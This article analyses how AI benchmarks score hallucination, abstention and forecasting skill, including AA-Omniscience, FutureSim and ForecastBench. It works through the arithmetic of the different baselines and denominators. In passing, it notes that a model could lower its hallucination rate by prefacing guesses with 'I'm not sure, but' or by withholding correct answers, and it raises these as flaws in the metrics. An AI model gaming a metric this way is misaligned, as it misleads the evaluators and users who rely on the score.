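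Which model looks best also depends on the penalty. Among the informed models, Gemini ranks first and Claude Opus 4.5 last at L = 0, and the whole order is reversed at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues caution that they ran every model at its default settings and didn't design the experiment to rank them. One model's version is also uncertain, because the paper lists GPT-5 but the code guide lists GPT-5.2.

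Gemini's lead at L = 1 should also be compared with a second trivial strategy, always answering. That strategy's score can be estimated from the results for informed models at L = 0, where the prompt told them never to abstain. Gemini got 71% right, so always answering at L = 1 would score about 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 (author's calculation). Meteorologists prefer the most accurate naive method as a baseline, and applying that rule here means comparing each model with the better of the two trivial strategies.

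| Model | Score at L = 1 | Always answering | Never answering | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.14 |

Most of Gemini's score came from knowing more answers. Grok gained the most from choosing which questions to answer.

Other ways of crediting abstention also produce negative scores. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) introduces a score based on how a model spreads its probability over all possible replies, including abstention. On half of the 12 benchmarks, all six models scored below zero.

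### Asking twice

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations, based on self-consistency. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then compares the two answers. If it judges that they agree, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know".

The method works because a model's invented facts tend to vary when the question is repeated. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. A model usually gives the same answer each time if it has learned the fact well. The method can't catch an error that the model repeats, and it requires extra model calls for every question.

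When Gemini wasn't told the penalty, the method cut its wrong answers from 28% to 9% but also its right answers from 71% to 61% (the wrong shares are the author's calculations from the scores). A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method, even though it raised the net score from 0.43 to 0.52. At L = 3, it would raise Gemini's score from −0.13 to 0.61 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.34, well above the score for never answering. GPT-5 would score 0.00, the same as never answering, and the other two models would stay below zero. At L = 9, all four would still be below zero (author's calculations).

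When the penalty was stated, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods. The result at zero is less persuasive because abstaining could earn nothing there, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The gain of 0.01 or 0.02 came from having a second try.

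### Abstaining without weighing the odds

A model can also score close to zero by abstaining on nearly everything. Moon's November 2026 study shows how easily this can happen. It covers 12 versions of small open models, from three stages of training in each of four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule, and the prompt stated the threshold.

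At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored lower than a model that never answers, between −0.23 and −1.08 points per question. Moon then added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain", and the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%.

If the models had been weighing their chances, they would also have abstained more when the threshold rose, as the rule requires. Instead, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining a question at one threshold but answering it at a stricter one.

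Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. Abstention was 55% when the prompt allowed "I don't know" without stating a threshold, and 9% when a request to keep the reply to a few words came before the question.

The models' accuracy counts against a more charitable explanation for the flat 91%, that they thought almost all their answers were less than 50% likely to be right. A model that thought this should abstain at every threshold from 50% up. But when forced to answer, the models got 47% right on average, which is more than that belief would imply, and many of their right answers could be identified in advance.

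Moon showed this by having a program decide whether to give the model's answer. The model answers every question and then judges whether its answer is true. A formula fitted to graded answers converts that judgement into a probability, and the program gives the answer only if the probability is above the threshold. The next table compares this method with the added line. The author converted the scores from Moon's scale to the penalty scale by dividing each gain over abstaining by 1 − t.

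| Threshold | Answered, with the added line | Score | Answered, with the outside program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 0.05 | 46% | 0.18 |
| 75% | 9% | 0.03 | 17% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 8% | −0.05 | 4% | 0.01 |

A program that let through every right answer and no wrong ones would score about 0.47 in every row, so neither method comes close to what is possible. The outside program at least responds to the threshold, but its advantage is clear only at 50%, and it learned from graded answers to the same questions. When its formula was fitted to one collection of trivia questions and applied to another, it scored lower at the 75% threshold than a model that never answers.

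In a further test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points.

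These results may not apply to frontier models, which did respond to the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. Size may matter even among open models, since one with 32 billion parameters scored 0.33 at the 75% threshold without the added line. But neither a score near zero nor a high abstention rate is enough to show that a model decides whether to answer based on its chance of being right. To test this, an evaluator has to change the threshold and see whether the model's decisions change with it.

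### FutureSim

The same reference appears in forecasting under a different name. *FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to AI agents, one day at a time. The agents could search the articles published up to that day and had to forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister. An agent could name up to five outcomes for each question, give each a probability, and revise its forecasts daily until the question resolved.

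The benchmark reports what it calls a Brier skill score. For each question, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over the named outcomes and the true one. This simplifies to

score = 2 × (probability given to the truth) − (sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities)

In Goel and colleagues' worked example, an agent gives the Seattle Seahawks a 55% chance of winning the Super Bowl, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10%. The Seahawks win, so the score is 1.10 − (0.3025 + 0.0625 + 0.01) = 0.725. Certainty in the right outcome scores 1, certainty in a wrong one scores −1, and making no prediction scores 0.

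This is therefore a skill score in the usual sense, but its reference is a forecaster who predicts nothing, which is easier to beat than climatology. Results on KalshiBench's yes-or-no questions show how much the choice of reference can change a score. Claude Opus 4.5 had a published skill of 0.057 against the base rate. Its Brier score of 0.227 doubles when summed over both outcomes, so it would get 1 − 2 × 0.227 = 0.55 on FutureSim's scale. GPT-5.2-XHigh had a published skill of −0.80, and its Brier score of 0.433 would give it 1 − 2 × 0.433 = 0.13. Saying 50% every time would get 0.50 (author's calculations).

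FutureSim's open-ended questions make it much harder to beat the score of zero that a model gets by never answering, because the agent has to think of the right outcome itself. GPT-5.5 came first with a positive score, and the outcome it ranked most likely was right about 25% of the time. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus, scored below zero in the software recommended for them. They scored above zero in software that Goel and colleagues designed for the task, which had better memory and included advice on how to forecast, so the negative scores reflect the whole system and not just the model.

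Low accuracy alone can't produce a negative score. If an agent names one outcome per question, is right a fraction a of the time and always states the probability c, its average score is 2ac − c², which is negative only when c is more than twice a (author's calculation). An agent that is right 10% of the time scores 0.01 if it always states 10%, and −0.03 if it always states 30%. The formula is not exact for agents whose forecasts vary, but any calibrated agent has an expected score of at least zero. Even GPT-5.5 was often overconfident. In 27% of the cases where its final top outcome was wrong, it had given that outcome a probability of at least 50%.

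In another experiment, Goel and colleagues started five models from the same poor set of forecasts, made by Qwen. All five still scored below zero at the end, although they had received feedback during the simulation that their forecasts were losing points as questions resolved. They could have scored higher by setting their remaining probabilities to zero.

Qwen made predictions on only 36.7% of the questions, while the other agents made predictions on all of them. Each skipped question scored zero, which pulled Qwen's average towards the reference. This complicates the comparison between agents, but Goel and colleagues found the same ranking when they used only the questions that every agent had predicted.

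The choice of questions also favours a model that never answers. Goel and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer from news up to June 2025, and on 229 of the remaining 330, none of the four best agents finally ranked the right outcome first. More easy questions would have raised the agents' scores but left the score for never predicting at zero.

A score below zero is therefore weak evidence of how an agent compares with people. To make that comparison, Goel and colleagues matched some of their questions with markets on Polymarket, where traders bet on events and the prices serve as the crowd's probabilities. GPT-5.5 was ahead of the market on the winner of the Super Bowl, which attracted about $700 million in trading, and on Portugal's presidential runoff. It did much worse than the market on the Grammys and on a British parliamentary by-election. On Nepal's next prime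 minister, it moved in the same direction as the crowd but a little later, partly because its news archive had no social media posts. Goel and colleagues give no overall score for these comparisons, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5.5 is better or worse than the market in general.

### When guessing beats silence

Uniform guessing and never answering can change places depending on the scoring rule. Suppose a question has k listed options and one of them is true. On FutureSim's scale, a forecaster who gives each option a probability of 1/k scores

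2 × (1/k) − k × (1/k)² = 2/k − 1/k = 1/k

This is always above zero, so guessing beats silence. Under the net score, the guesser has to pick one option. It gains a point with probability 1/k and otherwise loses one, so its expected score is

1/k − (1 − 1/k) = 2/k − 1

With two options this is zero, a tie with never answering. With three or more it is negative, and silence wins.

| Options | Uniform guess, FutureSim's score | Uniform guess, net score | Never answering, either score |
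|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0 |

The guesser knows equally little in both columns, but it can spread its probability across the options under FutureSim and must pick one under the net score. If it put all its probability on one random option under FutureSim's rule, it would score 1 when right and −1 when wrong, so it would also average 2/k − 1. With a general penalty L, picking at random scores better on average than never answering only when t is below 1/k.

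The result for FutureSim also assumes that the list contains the correct answer, but an agent that writes its own list can't be sure it does. If the answer is missing, the uniform forecast scores −1/k. If the list contains the answer with probability q, the expected score is (2q − 1)/k, so a uniform forecast is expected to score higher than not answering only when the list is more likely than not to contain the answer (author's derivation).

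The two rules are more closely related than they appear in the table. Suppose a model names one answer with confidence c and takes Kalai and colleagues' test at every threshold t from 0 to 1, answering whenever t is below c. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining t, then answering gains 1 − t over abstaining when the answer is right and loses t when it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, the gain is c − c²/2 for a right answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one, which is half of FutureSim's score in each case (author's derivation). FutureSim's score therefore measures how the model compares with one that never answers when all thresholds count equally, whereas the net score uses only the 50% threshold.

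### A useless model as the standard

One objection is that nobody wants a model that never answers. In their earlier paper, Kalai and colleagues call such a model "degenerate", since it avoids errors only by saying nothing. This baseline might also push developers towards models that decline to answer too often, as Moon's model did after one line was added to the prompt.

A reference can be informative without being useful, though. Climatology is a poor guide to whether to take an umbrella tomorrow, but a forecaster who can't beat it has shown no skill. The objection does show that the score shouldn't appear alone. At L = 3, a model that answers 5% of the questions and gets them all right earns 0.05 points per question. A model that answers everything and is right 76.25% of the time also earns (0.7625 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.05 (author's calculation). Most people would find these two models very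 different to use. Reporting coverage and accuracy on the answered questions beside the score shows the difference.

The other reply is to choose L by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. Suppose a programmer can look up a command in ten minutes. A right answer from the model saves those ten minutes, and a wrong one adds half an hour of debugging. Then L is 30/10 = 3, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues point out that the harm varies widely even between factual questions, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than overstating how many people a lift can carry. No single penalty is right for a benchmark that mixes such questions, so they recommend testing models at several.

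Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties are limited because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A test that states the penalty for a wrong answer measures whether a model can adjust to it, but in ordinary use the model also has to infer from the question how much a wrong answer would matter.

Scoring an abstention as zero assumes that the user is no worse off without an answer, which isn't always true. If an abstention is worth v points instead, answering has the higher expected score when p is above (L + v)/(1 + L) (author's derivation). With L = 3, a user who can turn to an expert might value an abstention at 0.6, which raises the threshold from 75% to 90%. For someone who has to choose a train in the next minute and would lose a point by staying on the platform, v is −1 and the threshold falls to 50%.

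## How can one model's hallucination rate look both low and high?

A model's hallucination rate depends on what total the evaluator divides its wrong answers by. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 24% of the questions in the AA-Omniscience test, but its published hallucination rate on that test was 72.6%. Both figures are correct, but the second excludes the questions the model got right from the total.

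### Three denominators

Evaluators use one of three totals:

- all questions
- attempted questions
- questions the model didn't answer correctly, whether it got them wrong or declined them

Each total suits a different purpose. A company can use the first to estimate how many false statements to expect for every 100 questions its staff ask. Someone who already has an answer can use the second to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. The third shows how often a model that fails to give the right answer makes something up instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

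Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs AA-Omniscience, reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% of all questions correctly. Of the remaining 32.8%, 72.6% were wrong answers, which is 0.726 × 32.8 = 23.8% of all questions. As a share of attempted questions, wrong answers were 23.8/93.4 = 25% (author's calculation). The 23.8% and 25% rates are close because Fable 5.1 rarely abstains.

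The next table gives the three rates for some simple strategies (author's calculation).

| Strategy | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of attempted questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers | 0% | Undefined (0/0) | 0% |
| Always answers, 50% right | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always answers, 99% right | 1% | 1% | 100% |

With the third denominator, a model that always answers has a rate of 100% however much it knows, because it never abstains and so every question it doesn't get right is a wrong answer. A model that never answers has a rate of 0% with the first and third denominators, and its rate is undefined with the second.

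Organizations rarely say which total they divide by. Kalai and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, use the share of all questions answered wrongly as the hallucination rate. Wei and colleagues, who built SimpleQA, report the share of attempted questions that a model gets right, which is one minus the second rate. Artificial Analysis uses the third rate.

Journalists sometimes mix up these denominators. A news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These can't be shares of the same total, since they add up to 142%. The figures are consistent if the rate uses the third denominator, the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly. The model was therefore wrong on 0.88 × 46% ≈ 40% of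 all questions, less than half the 88% that the article's definition implies.

### AA-Omniscience at launch

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models without web search or other tools on 6,000 short factual questions across 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The prompt specifies that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so a model can't calculate how confident it should be before answering.

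Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partly correct answers are accurate but have the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. They count as neither right nor wrong but are included in the third denominator. A reply of the form "I don't know, but it could be X or Y" counts as not attempted, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by starting its guesses with "I'm not sure, but".

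The test has three measures: accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly), the hallucination rate with the third denominator, and the net score, which Artificial Analysis originally called the Omniscience Index. Let a be accuracy and h the hallucination rate. The share of all questions answered wrongly is then h(1 − a), so

net score = a − h(1 − a)

multiplied by 100. Any two of the three measures give the third. This makes it possible to calculate the other two hallucination rates for four of the models tested at launch (author's calculations, leaving partly correct answers out of the attempts).

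| Model | Accuracy | Published hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of attempted questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch article, ranked Claude 4.5 Haiku first for avoiding hallucination, with a rate of 26%. Haiku also has the lowest rate when wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions. But when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right, about level with GPT-5 as the worst of the four models on that measure. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer from Haiku would therefore learn very little from the 26% figure.

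Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and, by a small margin, Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have come fourth, which they regard as a limitation of the measure. However, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. As with FutureSim, the choice of questions partly explains the low scores, because the developers made sure that leading models found them hard.

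Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for a wrong answer. A model would then need to be right on just over a third of the questions it answers to outscore one that never answers, and all four models in the table would meet that threshold.

### A higher rate from knowing more

There is a good argument for the third denominator, which leaves out correct answers. With the first two, a model can get a low rate just by knowing a lot, even if it makes something up whenever it doesn't know the answer. The third is meant to measure the model's honesty about its ignorance separately from how much it knows.

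The separation doesn't work very well, because failing to give the right answer isn't the same as not knowing. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and is perfectly calibrated. It should answer all of them, unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than nine times the reward for a right one. About ten answers will be wrong, and its hallucination rate will be 100%.

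Even an ideal model wouldn't get a rate of zero. A calibrated model gets its best net score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If that chance is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions, the model gets 37.5% of them right and 12.5% wrong, and declines the other half. It therefore answers 12.5/62.5 = 20% of the questions it doesn't get right, which is its hallucination rate (author's calculation). It could lower this rate only by declining questions it is more likely than not to get right.

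A model's rate can also rise when it learns something. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its rate is 25/50 = 50%. It then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline. It still gets 25 wrong, but the denominator shrinks to 30, so its rate rises to 83%, even though its net score improves from 25 to 45 (author's calculation). Conversely, a model can lower its rate by withholding correct answers.

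Something similar seems to have happened to Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55% and a net score of 40. By September, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 63.6% and an accuracy of 65.4% for the same model. The table adds the missing figures, calculated from the formula (author's calculations).

| Claude Fable 5 | Accuracy | Wrong, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
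|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 61% | 21% | 55% | 40 |
| September 2026 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |

The hallucination rate rose by almost nine points, although the share of wrong answers hardly changed and the net score improved. A change in grading may be the reason. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) began checking answers with a more capable model, which could have accepted some answers that the previous grader had marked as partly correct.

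### The latest results

Artificial Analysis now uses a revised version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions and can't be compared directly with the first. On November 1, 2026, a different model led on each of the three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

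Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% and Fable 5.1's net score was 46. The formula gives the rest (author's calculations).

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of attempted questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% | 54 |

Carbon is clearly more cautious than Fable 5.1, but the size of the difference depends on the denominator. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is about six times Carbon's with the published denominator, nearly five times with all questions as the denominator, and a little over three times with only attempted questions.

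Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 of the credit for a right one. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest, Fable 5.1 would score 57 and Carbon 56. With a 3-point penalty, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, barely above the 0 it would get for never answering (author's calculations).

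Argon's 4% is harder to interpret. Its net score wasn't among the top three, so it was at most 46, which means its accuracy was below 49% under the formula. Argon therefore seems to have got its very low rate partly by answering fewer questions correctly than Carbon or Fable 5.1.

By November 17, the accuracy ranking had already changed, with Claude Fable 5.2 in first place and GPT-6.2 Astra in second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

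### Models that hardly answer

Models with very little factual knowledge often have the lowest hallucination rates. In mid-September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%, on the first version of the test. Its name indicates that it has about a billion parameters, too few to store many specialist facts, so it presumably declined to answer nearly every question. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best net score (44), wasn't among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

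A low rate doesn't guarantee that a model beats never answering. Setting the net score to zero in the formula shows that a model needs an accuracy above

h/(1 + h)

For MiniCPM5-1B this is only about 1%. For Command A+, an open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere, it is 0.14/1.14 = 12%.

At its release in May 2026, Command A+ had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the test, 14%, and an accuracy of 9%. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) presents it as a model that "knows its limitations" and gives its net score as −4, below the zero it would have scored by declining every question. It declined most questions, but it got about 13% of all questions wrong and 9% right, so nearly three in five of its answers were wrong (author's calculation). A user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would have been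 better off not using it.

On v1.1, Command A+ still has a hallucination rate of 14%, now the third lowest. It probably still scores lower than a model that never answers. To score higher, it would need to raise its accuracy from 9% to more than 12%, and the new questions are harder for most models.

Command A+ may still be better than chance at picking questions it would get right, even though its threshold for answering is too low. It was right on about 41% of the questions it answered, and might well have been right much less often on those it declined. With the halved penalty, its score would be 9 − 6.4 = 2.6, slightly better than never answering (author's calculation).

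### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

OpenAI illustrates the trade-off with two of its small models. Kalai and colleagues give the models' results on SimpleQA, counting every reply as right, wrong or an abstention. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The next table ranks them on five measures (author's calculations, except for the first two rows).

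| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Never answering | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% | 0% | o4-mini |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% | 0% | GPT-5-mini |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 54% | 76% | Undefined | GPT-5-mini |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% | 0% | GPT-5-mini |
| Net score | −4 | −51 | 0 | GPT-5-mini |

o4-mini does better than GPT-5-mini only on accuracy. It gave 2 more right answers per 100 questions but also 49 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 4% of the credit for a right one. In almost any real use, wrong answers matter more than that, which makes GPT-5-mini the better model.

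OpenAI could accurately describe the improvement in several ways. Wrong answers fell by about two thirds as a share of all questions, and by about the same as a share of questions not answered correctly. As a share of attempted questions, they fell by less than a third, from 76% to 54%, so more than half of GPT-5-mini's answers were still wrong. This last measure matters most to someone reading an answer.

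If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, both models also have negative net scores, so they do worse than never answering. GPT-5-mini does better than never answering only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 22/26 ≈ 0.85 points, and o4-mini only if it is below 24/75 = 0.32 points.

### Five points for saying nothing

Artificial Analysis also combines several tests into one overall score out of 100, the Intelligence Index. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the total. It enters as two separate parts, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination", which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. Its contribution in points is therefore

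10a + 5(1 − h)

A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero, so it gets 5 points. The next table compares the points from hallucination rate with the net score (author's calculations; Command A+'s figures come from the first version of the test).

| Model or strategy | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Points in the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5.0 |
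| Always answers, 50% right | 50% | 100% | 0 | 5.0 |
| Command A+ | 9% | 14% | −4 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 46 | 8.4 |
| Always answers, 99% right | 99% | 100% | 98 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 54 | 10.3 |

A model that answered everything and was right 99% of the time would get fewer points from the contribution than Gemini 4 Carbon, which is right 59% of the time, because the 99% model would lose all 5 non-hallucination points for a handful of errors. The net score puts the 99% model far ahead.

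Whether a model scores better than one that never answers also depends on the measure. In the Index, a model gets more than the silent model's 5 points if its accuracy is above h/2, where h is its hallucination rate. Its net score is positive only if its accuracy is above h/(1 + h), which is a higher threshold unless the model always answers. Command A+ had a hallucination rate of 14% and an accuracy of 9%, so it passed the Index threshold of 7% but not the net score threshold of 12%.

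The points a model can get by refusing to answer matter most for weak models. Artificial Analysis' *Command A+* gives that model an overall score of 6. About 4.3 of those points come from its non-hallucination rate, leaving fewer than 2 for its accuracy and the other eight tests combined (author's calculation). North Mini Code, another Cohere model, scores 3 according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere*. A program that refused every task would score 5, more than North Mini Code, though it would presumably get nothing on the other eight tests.

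Five points out of 100 can matter at the top of the table, where the leaders are often very close. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 60 to 59. Carbon gets about 4.4 points from non-hallucination, almost three more than it would get with Fable 5.1's rate (author's calculation).

The incentives at that level are also slightly odd. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it currently declines. Its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% to 71%, because there would be fewer questions in the denominator. Its contribution to the Index would fall from 8.36 to 8.35 points (author's calculation). That loss is negligible, and could be a tiny gain with less rounded figures, but a model should get clear credit for replacing "I don't know" with the right answer, as it would on the net score, where it would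 gain a full point.

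## When are human experts the right reference?

Human experts are the right reference when an evaluator wants to know whether a model could do an expert's job. The evaluator has to measure the experts' score by experiment, and most disputes about whether AI has caught up with human forecasters are about the quality of that measurement.

### Which humans?

A claim that a model can replace experts needs domain experts as its reference. A hospital that wants software to take over prognoses from its cardiologists has to know how accurate cardiologists are on the same patients. An ordinary person is the natural reference for a claim that a model helps its users. If the model's probabilities are more accurate than a typical user's, that user would do better to use the model's.

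A trained forecaster has a good record of assigning probabilities to many kinds of events. The best known are the "superforecasters", who did consistently well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and researchers often use them to represent the best that people can do. A crowd or a market pools many people's views into one number. Beating a market price suggests that a model has information or judgement that the price doesn't include.

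It isn't obvious whether domain experts or superforecasters are the harder baseline to beat. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and domain experts who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

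A good human score shows that events are at least that predictable, but a model may still do better, so none of the four is an upper limit on predictability either.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench (original design described in Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares models with both the public and superforecasters. Every question is about something that hasn't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answer in training.

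A program collects questions each night from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting platforms, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. They supply "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other five are data series covering armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and facts from Wikipedia. The program uses templates to turn these into "dataset questions", such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. A new question set comes out every two weeks. Each set originally had 1,000 questions, split equally among the sources, and now has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. The overall score is the average of the market score and the dataset score.

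Karger and colleagues drew 200 questions from the models' set for a human comparison in July 2024. They recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and the survey company Prolific, and each person spent an hour on 20 questions. They also recruited 39 superforecasters, who had nine days. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and take on extra questions. Each question received an average of 49 forecasts from the public but only eight from superforecasters, and some received as few as three from superforecasters. The researchers scored each group's median forecast.

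The table gives their Brier scores and the author's calculation of skill against three references.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against always saying 50% | Skill against the public | Skill against superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.096 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Public (median) | 0.121 | 0.52 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.122 | 0.51 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
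| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown prices | 0.136 | 0.46 | −0.12 | −0.42 |

The best model of 2024 was therefore a decent forecaster, about as good as the public, or clearly worse than an expert, depending on the column. Claude nearly tied with the public overall, but did better on dataset questions (0.138 against 0.153) and worse on market questions (0.107 against 0.089), even though it had seen the market prices.

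### Comparing people and models on different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had not surveyed its superforecasters again by July 2026. Newer models have answered newer questions, which may be easier or harder, so the models' raw Brier scores aren't comparable with the superforecasters'.

FRI's solution is to subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from the squared error before averaging. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI fits a statistical model to everyone's forecasts:

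squared error = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

If models that usually do well all do badly on a question, its estimated difficulty goes up. Forecasters who share no questions can then be compared through a chain of models whose questions overlap. GPT-4.5, for example, shares no questions with the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's standing relative to them is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

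On market questions, this makes the adjusted score a kind of skill score that uses a difference instead of a ratio. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, calculates it for the superforecasters. On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Their ordinary skill score, with the market as the reference, is 1 − 0.0830/0.1003 = 0.17 (author's calculation).

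ForecastBench also has some trivial forecasters. Its "Imputed Forecaster" submits the market price on the due date for every market question, so its adjusted market score is exactly zero. On dataset questions, ForecastBench assigns a forecast of 50% when a model gives no answer, so a model that never answers is another trivial forecaster.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has used a scale called the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

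Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On FRI's index, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. To convert an adjusted score to this scale, FRI first adds back the average difficulty of the whole question pool, which changes over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although their forecasts dated from July 2024. According to Dominus, the index fell because the pool had become harder.

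### Has AI reached parity?

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The public's median forecast, second on the leaderboard a year earlier, had fallen to 22nd. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that linear trend continued, they would match the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

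By the following March, the projection had moved back to March 2027. It moved again, to May 2027, when FRI adopted the Brier Index, because a straight trend in Brier scores becomes curved when you take their square root. Kučinskas and colleagues call this shift a modelling artefact and say they have no strong evidence that either trend is straighter. Superforecasters were more cautious. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

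In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, is a pipeline that searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. In a test of whether the superforecasters were better, its p-value was 0.41, while systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

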